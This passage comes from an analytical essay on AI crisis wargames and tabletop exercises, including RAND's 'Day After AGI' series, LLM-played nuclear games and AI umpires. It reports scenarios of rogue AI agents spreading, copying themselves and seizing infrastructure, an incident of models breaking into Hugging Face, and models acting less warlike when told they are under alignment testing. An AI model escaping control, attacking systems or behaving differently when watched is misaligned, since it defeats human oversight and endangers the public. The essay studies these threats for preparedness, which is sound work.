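In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which also draws on tabletop exercises. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, companies make their AI research public, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Kwa's game with the cautious America closely resembled this plan, but its happy ending gives the plan little support because the game assumed the hardest part, an American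 government willing and able to lead such a deal. At most, the game explored what might happen once such a government was in place.

### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project defends its exercises by arguing that working through a policy in detail exposes steps that don't work. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) calls this method scenario scrutiny. A policy's supporter tries to write a plausible story of how it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is still acting in their own interests.

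The essay's best example comes from the group's work on the story that became *AI 2040*. In it, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had built an AI that programs better than any person. They then realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. So they added a crash programme to the story to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities as well.

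Like Van Auken's question about repairing battleships, this one had an answer outside the story, because an engineer could tell the writers whether the technology existed.

Another example is weaker. In the world of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't know whether its best AI is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The essay argues that a law making AI companies pay for the harm they cause would do nothing to resolve this. That is probably true of that world, but the law might help in the future imagined by someone who mainly worries about criminals misusing AI. The group accepts this, and says the method at least makes people argue about which future they expect. It also treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement, like the drawings a builder submits with a bid.

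One reader objected that leaders often ignore their country's interests, and cited President Trump's tariffs. The AI Futures Project replied that the test is only a sanity check. It said that needing a major power to act against its own incentives counts against a plan, but that someone might still argue the power will do so. Another reader pointed out that a scenario also makes assumptions about who has the authority to make each decision. For example, a scenario can have a president order a pause in one sentence, but the pause may need a law, a court's approval and the cooperation of several companies.

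Playing a policy out has an advantage here over writing it down, because other people supply the opponent's replies, as they did in Green's role-plays. The group makes a similar point about its exercise, in which each player pursues the goals of one role. Both methods carry the danger that Carroll's and Tetlock's experiments revealed. The essay warns of this danger, and also that people may feel surer of their views while still confused about the parts they skipped.

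### Animal advocates in 2029

In Warsaw in September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement used an adapted version of the exercise to test their strategies. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the game, which had four rounds and lasted three hours. The organisers matched people to roles they knew something about, including governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and campaigners.

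The story began in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens to parts of Africa. Campaigners fought it, but consumers cared more about cheap and reliable meat. In the first round, the United States banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for farming, and the strike helped until the company had AGI and no longer needed them. As war between the United States and China came closer, governments cared about food supplies and very little about how animals lived.

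The leaders concluded that public pressure campaigns would be too slow. The organisers advised building coalitions early, getting to know people at AI companies, preparing for sudden large donations from newly rich AI employees, and talking more about food security. One player said the animal groups had been "woefully underprepared", and another thought the movement should stop relying on what had worked over the past ten years.

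Some of this advice makes sense without the game. A charity that depends on its tax status can ask a lawyer what would happen if it lost that status. The conclusion about slow campaigns is less secure, because the organisers set the timeline and announced AGI after the second round, which left no time for a five-year campaign to succeed. Players were struck that an earlier run had also ended with the two powers close to war, but both runs came from the same parent exercise, so the two results aren't independent. The organisers say that next time they would make players focus more on animals and less on the AI race.

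Sentient Futures also suggests that real events made the game's more outrageous moments seem less implausible. In the game, a donor tried to assassinate the US president, and the day after the game, the activist Charlie Kirk was murdered. The victim and circumstances were different, so the match means little. The game also included a threat to charities' tax status, but a real threat had arisen earlier that year, so the players may have borrowed it.

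The organisers sent out a feedback form but have reported no later follow-up. More than a year on, someone could fairly easily ask the 19 leaders whether they had joined a coalition, planned for a windfall or dropped a campaign, and compare their answers with those of leaders who hadn't played. One player said the game had made them sad, and the comparison would show whether it had also changed what players did, though not whether their new strategies were better.

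### Six hours or an hour and a half

A player who had taken part in an AI Futures game of more than six hours felt that a different game, lasting an hour and a half, had taught them about as much. They said so in a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by a game designer who had attended the same short game in Berkeley. About 40 people played the short game over three rounds, with almost no rules on what a team could do in a turn.

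If the player was right, players learned at least four times as much per hour from the short game. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible. If the main lesson of either game is that rivals make it hard to slow down, players may grasp it in the first hour. The extra hours would then be worthwhile only if players learned something else, such as how to negotiate the details of a treaty.

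The same player wanted accurate responses to players' more inventive strategies, but complained that in both games the responses depended on how quickly the person running the game could make something up.

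## Rehearsals of AI emergencies by governments and companies

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", which follow a story that RAND writes beforehand. Each two-hour session has two turns. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the national security adviser.

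In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they discuss what the president should do. In the second, the expert describes new developments, which usually make the crisis worse. The players discuss the crisis again and review their first recommendations. Notetakers record everything, and RAND's analysts compare the notes from different groups that faced the same scenario.

With a fixed story, the facilitator doesn't have to rule on whether a player's idea works, so a wrong ruling can't teach players something false. But players never see what their decisions would have led to. For example, a committee that ordered every self-driving car off the road would hear much the same second briefing as one that did nothing.

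By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. At two hours per session, that is about 700 individual turns at playing, so unless many people came back, a typical player practised only once. RAND's undated web page *"Day After" AGI Games* now lists the number of simulations as "hundreds".

Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness" and says the exercises bring "structured feedback" to a largely speculative area of policy. Players get some feedback, since a colleague at the table can object that a plan is illegal or too slow. But they don't get the kind Kahneman and Klein had in mind, because they never find out whether the plan worked. RAND also says the games help people refine their decisions in a crisis. Its reports on individual scenarios list what players said they needed,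 but don't cover what players learned or measure whether their decisions improved.

### An attack with no known attacker

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks hit other countries. The players don't know who is responsible until a week later in the scenario, when they learn that AI agents, systems that act on their own, carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

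RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario with four groups, starting in spring 2025. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the actions players wanted to take depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
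| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

The players saw that they couldn't combine these responses. A government mobilising against China in the Taiwan Strait will find it very hard to ask China for help with its computer networks.

Suppose the committee puts the chances at 45% for China, 30% for rogue AI and 25% for terrorists. China is the most likely culprit, but a response aimed at China would have a 55% chance of being wrong, and the United States would then have antagonised a country whose help it needed. Players in all four groups therefore wanted the government to invest in identifying attackers faster.

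They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret responses. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials may still regret some of these steps, for example if they isolate a data centre that a hospital depends on and the attacker was never in it.

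The finding about attribution is one of the most solid in the series because it doesn't depend on the AI scenario being accurate. The same problem arises whenever the evidence is ambiguous and the best responses conflict. The ending is a less reliable source of lessons. Players who argued for restraint towards China in the first turn will probably feel vindicated when they learn that AI agents were responsible. If RAND had made China the attacker, the same players might have concluded that restraint was a mistake. RAND could reduce this effect by changing the culprit between sessions.

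### What the players found missing

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, or how officials would coordinate with the many companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players thought each machine would need a physical off switch, in case the attacker had taken over its software. When players tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

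Players also wanted experts who could quickly analyse an AI model, trace its owner and say whether the attack was an accident. Many noted that most people with those skills work for private companies. Other requests included backups for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China that both governments had used before the crisis. Suggested counterattacks ranged from isolating one data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. One group realised that the agents might control the phone and internet networks that officials would need to organise a response.

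Two groups wanted a plan for talking to the public but couldn't agree on what people should do. Some players thought civilians could help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The length of this list is weak evidence of how badly prepared the United States is. RAND designed the exercise to find out what players lacked, and players didn't have to pay for items or choose between them. The analysts also included needs that the discussion only implied. A player who says the government has no plan may not know about one that exists. Smith and colleagues count only 17 current or former US officials among the 50 players, and one session had a single official among 12 players. Most of the others were analysts, who might not know what plans an agency has.

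RAND intends to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities available, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. This is a good use of a repeatable exercise because it could show whether knowing the attacker's identity changes what a committee recommends. It won't show whether anyone can build such a capability, since RAND can tell the players who the attacker is.

### Findings that officials can check now

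Some of these gaps are facts about the present, so officials can investigate them without waiting for an AI emergency.

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Is there a procedure for shutting down a fleet of robots or self-driving cars? | Ask for the document, then try the procedure on a few vehicles |
| Who has the authority to order a shutdown? | Have lawyers identify the legal power and the official who holds it |
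| Whom would officials call at an AI company or in Beijing? | Ring the number at night and see who answers |
| Could agencies work together if the usual networks failed? | Run a drill without them |

No such check can show officials how rogue agents would behave. Nobody knows whether the agents would spread faster than people could unplug machines, whether separate copies would cooperate, or whether they would bargain. In the second turn, the players asked for a psychological analysis of the agents, which the exercise couldn't supply. A shutdown procedure that works on a fleet of taxis might fail against agents that had already copied themselves elsewhere. Still, having no procedure would be a problem under almost any assumption about the agents.

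Detecting an AI intruder falls somewhere between these two kinds of question. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (July 2026) described how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were in a testing environment, and researchers had turned off the models' safeguards. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after someone had notified the FBI.

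Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, told Axios that any organisation should be able to say whether it could spot an AI operating inside its network and shut it down fast. A company could test this by releasing a harmless agent into a closed part of its network and timing the response. The result might not hold for later agents, which may be better at hiding.

The Hugging Face attack was far smaller than the one in Robot Insurgency, but it makes part of the scenario more believable. AI agents attacked another organisation, reportedly without their own developer knowing, so investigators of a future attack might well start without knowing who was responsible. The incident is not evidence that agents could take over the world's factories, as they do in the scenario.

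The lack of a back channel to China also seems to have been a real gap. In November 2026, more than a year after RAND's sessions, Representative James Walkinshaw was still calling for a permanent dialogue on AI. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) quotes him saying that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do". The two governments could have a private channel that he didn't mention, but his appeal suggests that whatever exists isn't enough. An exercise can identify a gap without anyone closing it, as happened with the health exercises before COVID-19.

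### A virus and two moonshots

RAND has reported more sessions of its Viral Uplift scenario than of Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 players. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

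The players' advice again depended on a few judgments, but these were harder to settle than the attacker's identity in Robot Insurgency, which investigators could in principle find within days. Players disagreed over whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely, and over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They also had to decide what would justify retaliation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. A two-hour committee discussion can't establish how much AI helps someone make a virus, and repeating it with other committees doesn't change that.

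The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Their agreement is not very surprising, since a scenario about an escaped virus makes people wish they had noticed it sooner. The recommendation is still fairly safe, because early warning would also help against a natural outbreak and officials can check how good the present system is. A recommendation to restrict AI models depends much more on how accurately the scenario describes what those models can do.

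Players' existing beliefs mattered even more in Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Six groups learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have built it and wanted government support. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

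Neither side could have learned from the exercise that it was wrong. Researchers can still use the exercise to see which beliefs drive the disagreement, and therefore which evidence might change officials' minds. Players may benefit mainly from hearing a colleague defend the opposite view.

### Rehearsals in Europe, the Pentagon and Congress

In June 2024, federal officials, AI developers and security companies ran their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

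RAND's European branch has since run Day After exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so pressure on the developer no longer solved the problem.

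Officials spent time arguing about whether they were facing a national crisis because no one had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, and had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. A ministry can check this week whether it has the same three gaps. It could also fix the first one fairly easily by writing down a threshold, such as a number of hospitals offline or hours without electronic payments, although choosing a good threshold would take more work.

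The US Army used a tabletop exercise on 27 April 2026 mainly to gather ideas. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon with 14 executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the scenario, set during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy's AI attacked Army networks and adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* compares the format to a seminar. Each executive suggested what to do, and officers and officials asked questions.

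Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 things to think about, none of which was a product. He thought the most important was how much risk the Army should accept from AI agents that act without a person's approval. The Army might give them more freedom in wartime than in peacetime. The question is sensible, but the exercise assumed that human defenders would be too slow, so it isn't evidence that they would be. The Army also wanted to adopt AI agents faster, and some of the companies it asked for advice sell them.

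The Army intended to buy some of the suggested tools and test them with two cyber defence units, starting pilots within 30 to 90 days. These tests could give it much better feedback on the executives' advice, by showing whether a tool misses intruders that the Army has planted on a network or shuts down a supply system by mistake.

In July 2026, US representatives considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in an exercise hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Robot Insurgency also involves attacks on American infrastructure, but with a different culprit. Playing both games is better preparation than facing the same culprit twice, because a representative who played only the CSIS game might be too quick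 to blame China for the next unexplained power cut.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI but would struggle because the economy depends on AI investment and people have already downloaded many capable models.

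Most of this planning is about educating members of Congress. The executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after an emergency. That may be prudent for the companies, but it doesn't necessarily prepare them to stop a runaway agent.

### Thirty years of cyber-catastrophes

Five days after the Axios story, Sean Lawson, a longtime critic of predictions of cyber-catastrophe, responded with *The Day After 2* (Lawson 2026), which argues that Americans have heard the same kind of story for thirty years. He says that somebody presents a disaster as inevitable, assumes that the public will panic, and predicts that Washington will act only afterwards, unless the story frightens officials into acting sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it. Lawson's book *Cybersecurity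 Discourse in the United States* points out that no cyberattack had come close to the predicted catastrophes.

Lawson traces the "day after" idea to a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. RAND turned the idea into a method for exercises in the early 1990s and soon applied it to cyberattacks. In one scenario, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. A real war with Iran was under way when Lawson wrote, and cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses.

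RAND's own record supports some of this. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise, also about a conflict with Iran, that RAND ran six times in the first half of 1995. The players worried that the United States wouldn't know who was attacking it, and they wanted someone in the White House to take charge. Thirty years later, the players in Robot Insurgency were still asking how to identify an attacker. The government may never have solved the problem, but the two results aren't independent, because the same organisation used much the same method and gave players a similar mystery. Showing that the problem had lasted would require checking the government's actual capabilities.

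The players in 1995 and 2025 disagreed about shutdowns. In 1995 they broadly agreed that shutting down infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that it was even possible in a crisis. In 2025 every group wanted to shut down machines, although they also doubted that the government could. Both sets of players may have been right, because the threats were different, but neither exercise tested a shutdown, so the players' agreement is only weak evidence of whether one would work.

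Molander and colleagues also noticed that players almost always came to see the problem as larger during the exercise. The same happened to them, because the longer they worked on the subject, the more problems they found without good solutions. This could be learning or the effect of imagination that Carroll found. Either way, a player's increased worry isn't separate evidence that an attack is coming. Lawson makes the same point about journalists.

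The example of Iran is weaker evidence because it compares one scenario with one war three decades later, which reveals little about how often such exercises mislead people. The longer record is more informative but still limited. If a cyber-catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of thirty quiet years in a row would be about 4% (0.9³⁰), compared with about 55% if the yearly chance were 2%. The record is therefore evidence against claims that disaster was imminent, but not against the view that it was unlikely and worth preparing for. More capable AI may also have raised the yearly chance, and old data can't rule that out.

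Many industry insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major AI incident within six to 12 months. If none has happened by the end of October 2027, Lawson will have another failed prediction to cite, provided people agree on what counts as major.

He also compares the companies' exercises to marketing aimed at Congress, and their emphasis on educating lawmakers fits that description. A company that stands to gain can still be right about a danger, but lawmakers have good reason to ask for evidence beyond the scenario. The comparison applies less to RAND because it doesn't sell AI models.

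An OpenAI spokesperson had partly answered Lawson before he wrote, telling Curi that the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" and help it prepare for a variety of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment. RAND would probably answer that it is preparing people, not predicting anything, as Girven had said a year earlier. It could add, as Smith and colleagues do when explaining their choice of scenario, that losing control of AI might do so much harm that officials should prepare for it even though nobody knows how it would happen.

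Lawson accepts that it is important to plan for uncertain dangers, so he and RAND may disagree less about whether to hold exercises than about what to conclude from them. The disagreement matters most when an agency decides how much to spend. A backup system that costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 2%. An exercise can help officials see what the backup would have to do, but they have to estimate the chance of needing it from other evidence, such as real intrusions and tests of AI models. That estimate should include storms and ordinary cyberattacks if the same backup would help with those.

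## Language models as players and umpires

The designers of Intelligence Rising took almost four years to run 43 games, and most participants in RAND exercises probably take part only once. Human games are slow because somebody has to gather the players, brief them and work out the results of their moves. Language models can play at any hour and start again immediately. League and Dawson (2026) say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players allow hundreds of games to be run in hours, instead of dozens over months.

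That solves only part of the problem, because feedback has to be accurate as well as plentiful. A model umpiring a simulated AGI crisis has no more records of real ones to draw on than a human facilitator does.

### How a model takes a turn

The organiser gives the model a written prompt that sets out which side it plays, what has happened so far and sometimes what that side wants. The model replies with a move, either chosen from a menu (protest, blockade or strike, for example) or of its own devising, as in the open-ended games that Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Shall We Play a Game?* A person, a rulebook or another model then determines what the move achieves. The organiser adds the result to the story and the next turn begins.

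In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built a system called Snow Globe that can play an ally or an enemy, invent new events in response to the players' decisions, judge the results, or run a whole game without people. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA held in April 2025. Six people planned a response to a crisis between countries with invented names, and each had an AI assistant with a particular temperament. When a player asked the assistant called the Aggressor for military options, it produced a detailed list of aggressive ones.

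Models don't always stay in character. In earlier tests, a small model called Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when this didn't suit the character it was playing. If an organiser uses such a model to play six different opponents, all six may behave in much the same way.

The players rated the April game 4.25 out of 5 on average. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. An assistant can also seem accurate when it is wrong, and only one player, who had much more practice at writing prompts than the others, asked for its sources.

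Brennan and colleagues call AI umpiring "hallucination with purpose" because the umpire has to invent unplanned consequences that still make sense in the game. Human facilitators do much the same.

### Peaceful until told to win

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a game between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries in a long-standing border dispute. Language models played both sides and could make any move. In the first version, each side set its own aims, and the two sides avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on the battlefield. They avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes.

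Earlier studies had given reason to expect escalation from the start. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95% of the games. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes an older experiment in which all five models tested escalated in some form.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the text that models learn from. Nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if the enemy believes it.

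Kenneth Payne suggests that the cause may be a common form of training based on people's ratings of a model's answers. But in the experiment Stanford HAI describes, the most escalatory of the five models was the only one without this training. This is evidence against his explanation, though it comes from only one model.

League and Dawson suspect that the rules of the game explain why their results differed from Kenneth Payne's. Their first two versions differed from his games in at least two ways, giving the players no goal and no menu of moves. They ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell which difference mattered, or whether either did.

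Kwa's two AI Futures games left a similar puzzle, but such puzzles are easier to investigate with AI players. League and Dawson propose testing every combination of goals and menus with one fixed model and one scenario, which would take a few hundred runs. Suppose each of the four combinations is run 100 times, and the model uses nuclear weapons in 30 games without a set goal and 50 with one. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Playing 400 games with people would take about 35 years at the pace of Intelligence Rising.

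Designers could also use AI players to test their own rules. In Intelligence Rising, where no team chose to delay deployment, they could add several turns after deployment and see whether AI players began to delay it. If so, the longer game would be worth trying with people, since the AI runs alone wouldn't show what human players would do, let alone company directors.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect the results. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers told models that they were being tested for alignment, roughly whether they behave as people intend. Every model became less warlike on average, partly because they used a lower and narrower part of the answer scale. The researchers don't treat this as proof of deception, but an organiser who mentions a safety test in the prompt may get a gentler opponent.

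In some exercises a person plays the AI, as Adler did for the AI Futures Project. Giving that role to a real model wouldn't necessarily make the exercise more realistic. Today's models aren't superintelligent either, and the organisers would influence how dangerous the AI was through the prompt, much as they already do when they set the odds on the dice.

### A Russia that kept its temper

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort. The game's five turns covered about 24 hours of the crisis.

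The prompt penalised escalation and gave Russian institutions different weights, which could change during the game. If NATO used force, for example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. Each turn, the model had to combine the weights and the penalty into a single national decision. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also began underwater operations that Russia could deny.

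The attachés and outside specialists on Russia found much of this realistic, and the model's moves split the allies over whether to press on or hold back. But the experts also found the model too reasonable. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons or did anything out of proportion, and it never had Vladimir Putin contact another leader directly. One expert said the Kremlin isn't always so logical and measured.

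Models used nuclear weapons in nearly all of Kenneth Payne's games, while the model in the Arctic game never threatened to. The games differed in their models, crises and instructions, and Wolfe thinks the escalation penalty rewarded caution. Wolfe suggests adding triggers, such as a sharp rise in risk-taking after a humiliation. That could make the opponent more believable, but the organisers would then be deciding how often Russia lashes out. In *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions could capture how weird people are.

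The specialists knew how Russia had behaved in real crises, so their opinion is stronger evidence than ordinary face validity. But their opinion was the only test of the game, whereas a flight simulator must also match recordings of real flights. The institute also didn't have a second group of attachés face human experts playing Russia, so nobody can tell whether the model was a better or worse opponent than a person.

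*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models handled a crisis between the United States and China, though the models it tested are now old. According to Kenneth Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to distinguish meaningfully between different kinds of opponent.

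Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, describe a simulated crisis over an American destroyer that breaks down in the Taiwan Strait. A human committee and a committee run by GPT-4 managed the crisis at the same time. Because there was only one committee of each kind, any difference between them might be no larger than the difference between two human committees. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the study is not a good guide to how today's models would play.

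### A thousand runs of the same mistake

Suppose real leaders would use nuclear weapons in 10% of crises of a certain kind, but a model playing them does so 40% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, but assuming one shows what repetition can and can't fix. For a given number of runs, n, the model's result will fall within this distance of 40% about 95% of the time:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / n)

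| Runs | Where the result will usually fall | Model's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% to 70% | 30 percentage points |
| 100 | 30% to 50% | 30 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% | 30 percentage points |

Running a simulation more times narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove systematic bias. A researcher who can see that the answer is very uncertain after ten runs can report 40%, give or take 3 points, after 1,000 and be confident in a wrong answer. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale.

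Human players share biases too. League and Dawson note that games push them to act when real leaders might wait. But a new group of people brings at least some new habits and experience, while rerunning the same model repeats its bias. Using several models helps if their faults differ. If one model uses nuclear weapons in 40% of runs and another in 5%, at least one must be a poor guide to real leaders. Two models that both use them in 40% of runs may have learned from the same books on deterrence.

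To find a model's bias, researchers need to compare its output with something outside the model, such as past conflicts of the kind Green used. In-Q-Tel has connected Snow Globe to a dataset of 496 historical crises, which could provide many test cases. But a model's training data may already include how those crises ended. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

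Changing the names, as Green did, may not stop a model trained on a lot of history from recognizing the events. League and Dawson therefore suggest starting with the exact historical record and changing more and more of it until the model stops repeating what happened. This would help researchers find out when a model's moves respond to the game, but they would still have no past AGI crisis to compare the results with.

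### When the umpire is a model

Epstein's study measures how often AI umpires change their rulings, using 378 player actions from nine games about the break-in at Hugging Face. A player states the odds of success, the umpire turns them into a target number, and the player must roll at least that number on a 20-sided die. If the target is 11, the player has a 50% chance. If the umpire raises it to 13, the chance falls to 40%, and a player who rolled an 11 or 12 now fails. Epstein kept the rolls fixed, so any change in the outcome came from the umpire.

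Running the same model umpire again on the same moves changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the model could only adjust the rulebook's target, and 14% to 16% when it set the target itself. The higher range is about six of the 42 actions in an average game. Switching from Anthropic's Opus 5 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro added only about 3 percentage points to the share of outcomes that changed, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference.

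Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. A player whose plan was among those 40 might have learned the opposite lesson. The judges' estimates of the odds didn't show which rulings were fragile either.

Epstein proposes that anyone who uses an AI judge should publish an adjudication statement, a paragraph on how the judging worked. Under the proposal, they would choose the method before the model, report how often the judge disagrees with itself, and count the rulings behind each conclusion. One published finding from the Hugging Face exercise rested on only 15 rulings. The proposal is mainly for people who use AI to grade other AI systems' work without an answer key, but it would suit exercises too. It would take little effort and would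 expose unstable results, though Epstein points out that a stable ruling isn't necessarily right.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, wants much stricter safeguards. Matlin names five failures, and each is easy to imagine in an exercise about AI:

| Failure | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A minister who already wants to nationalise an AI company presents a game's result as independent support |
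| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that nationalisation fails, but nobody can find out why |
| Role collapse | The models playing China, the United States and a company all start behaving like the same helpful assistant |
| Escalation through adjudication | Every player is cautious, but the umpire keeps ruling that rivals misread their moves |
| Failure of strategic imagination | No player tries anything that isn't already in the textbooks |

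The failures can reinforce one another when models act as both players and umpires. A model that readily proposes a limited nuclear strike may also rule that the strike works.

Matlin argues that nobody should use a game with language models to inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that something is safe enough for a particular use, backed by evidence that others can check. Matlin thinks ordinary benchmarks can't provide this evidence and, for now, would use open-ended wargames only to look for faults in AI agents that might influence real decisions. If an AI adviser recommends a needless nuclear strike in a game, that is a good reason not to rely on it in a crisis, but an adviser that behaves well in the game may still fail in a different crisis.

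Panda and Reddie similarly say that games played only by models provide data about models, not about people. League and Dawson agree, but expect leaders to rely more on AI advice, which would make the models' behaviour worth studying in its own right.

Governments have long used human wargames without safety cases, and human umpires also make hidden and biased rulings. League and Dawson think AI players should have to match human play, not be perfect. That seems a fair standard when organisers only want ideas to investigate. But officials may trust a percentage from 1,000 runs more than a colleague's opinion, even if the percentage has no better basis.

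Nobody could write a convincing safety case today for a game about an AGI crisis, because there is no evidence that an umpire's rulings match reality. Matlin's rule would therefore effectively ban using such games for policy. This seems right for a game's estimate of the likelihood of war, but too strict for a finding that officials can check for themselves, such as a missing shutdown procedure.

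### Cheaper practice

Cyber defence training is a promising use for AI because organisers can check whether a simulated attack works. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Singapore Armed Forces built to plan attacks for large exercises. Human experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack routes for one three-day exercise. The system searches the exercise network for weaknesses, tries to exploit each one, and combines those that work into a route. This cuts preparation from months to days. The AI must prove each break-in by creating a file on the target machine, and a separate check confirms that the file is there.

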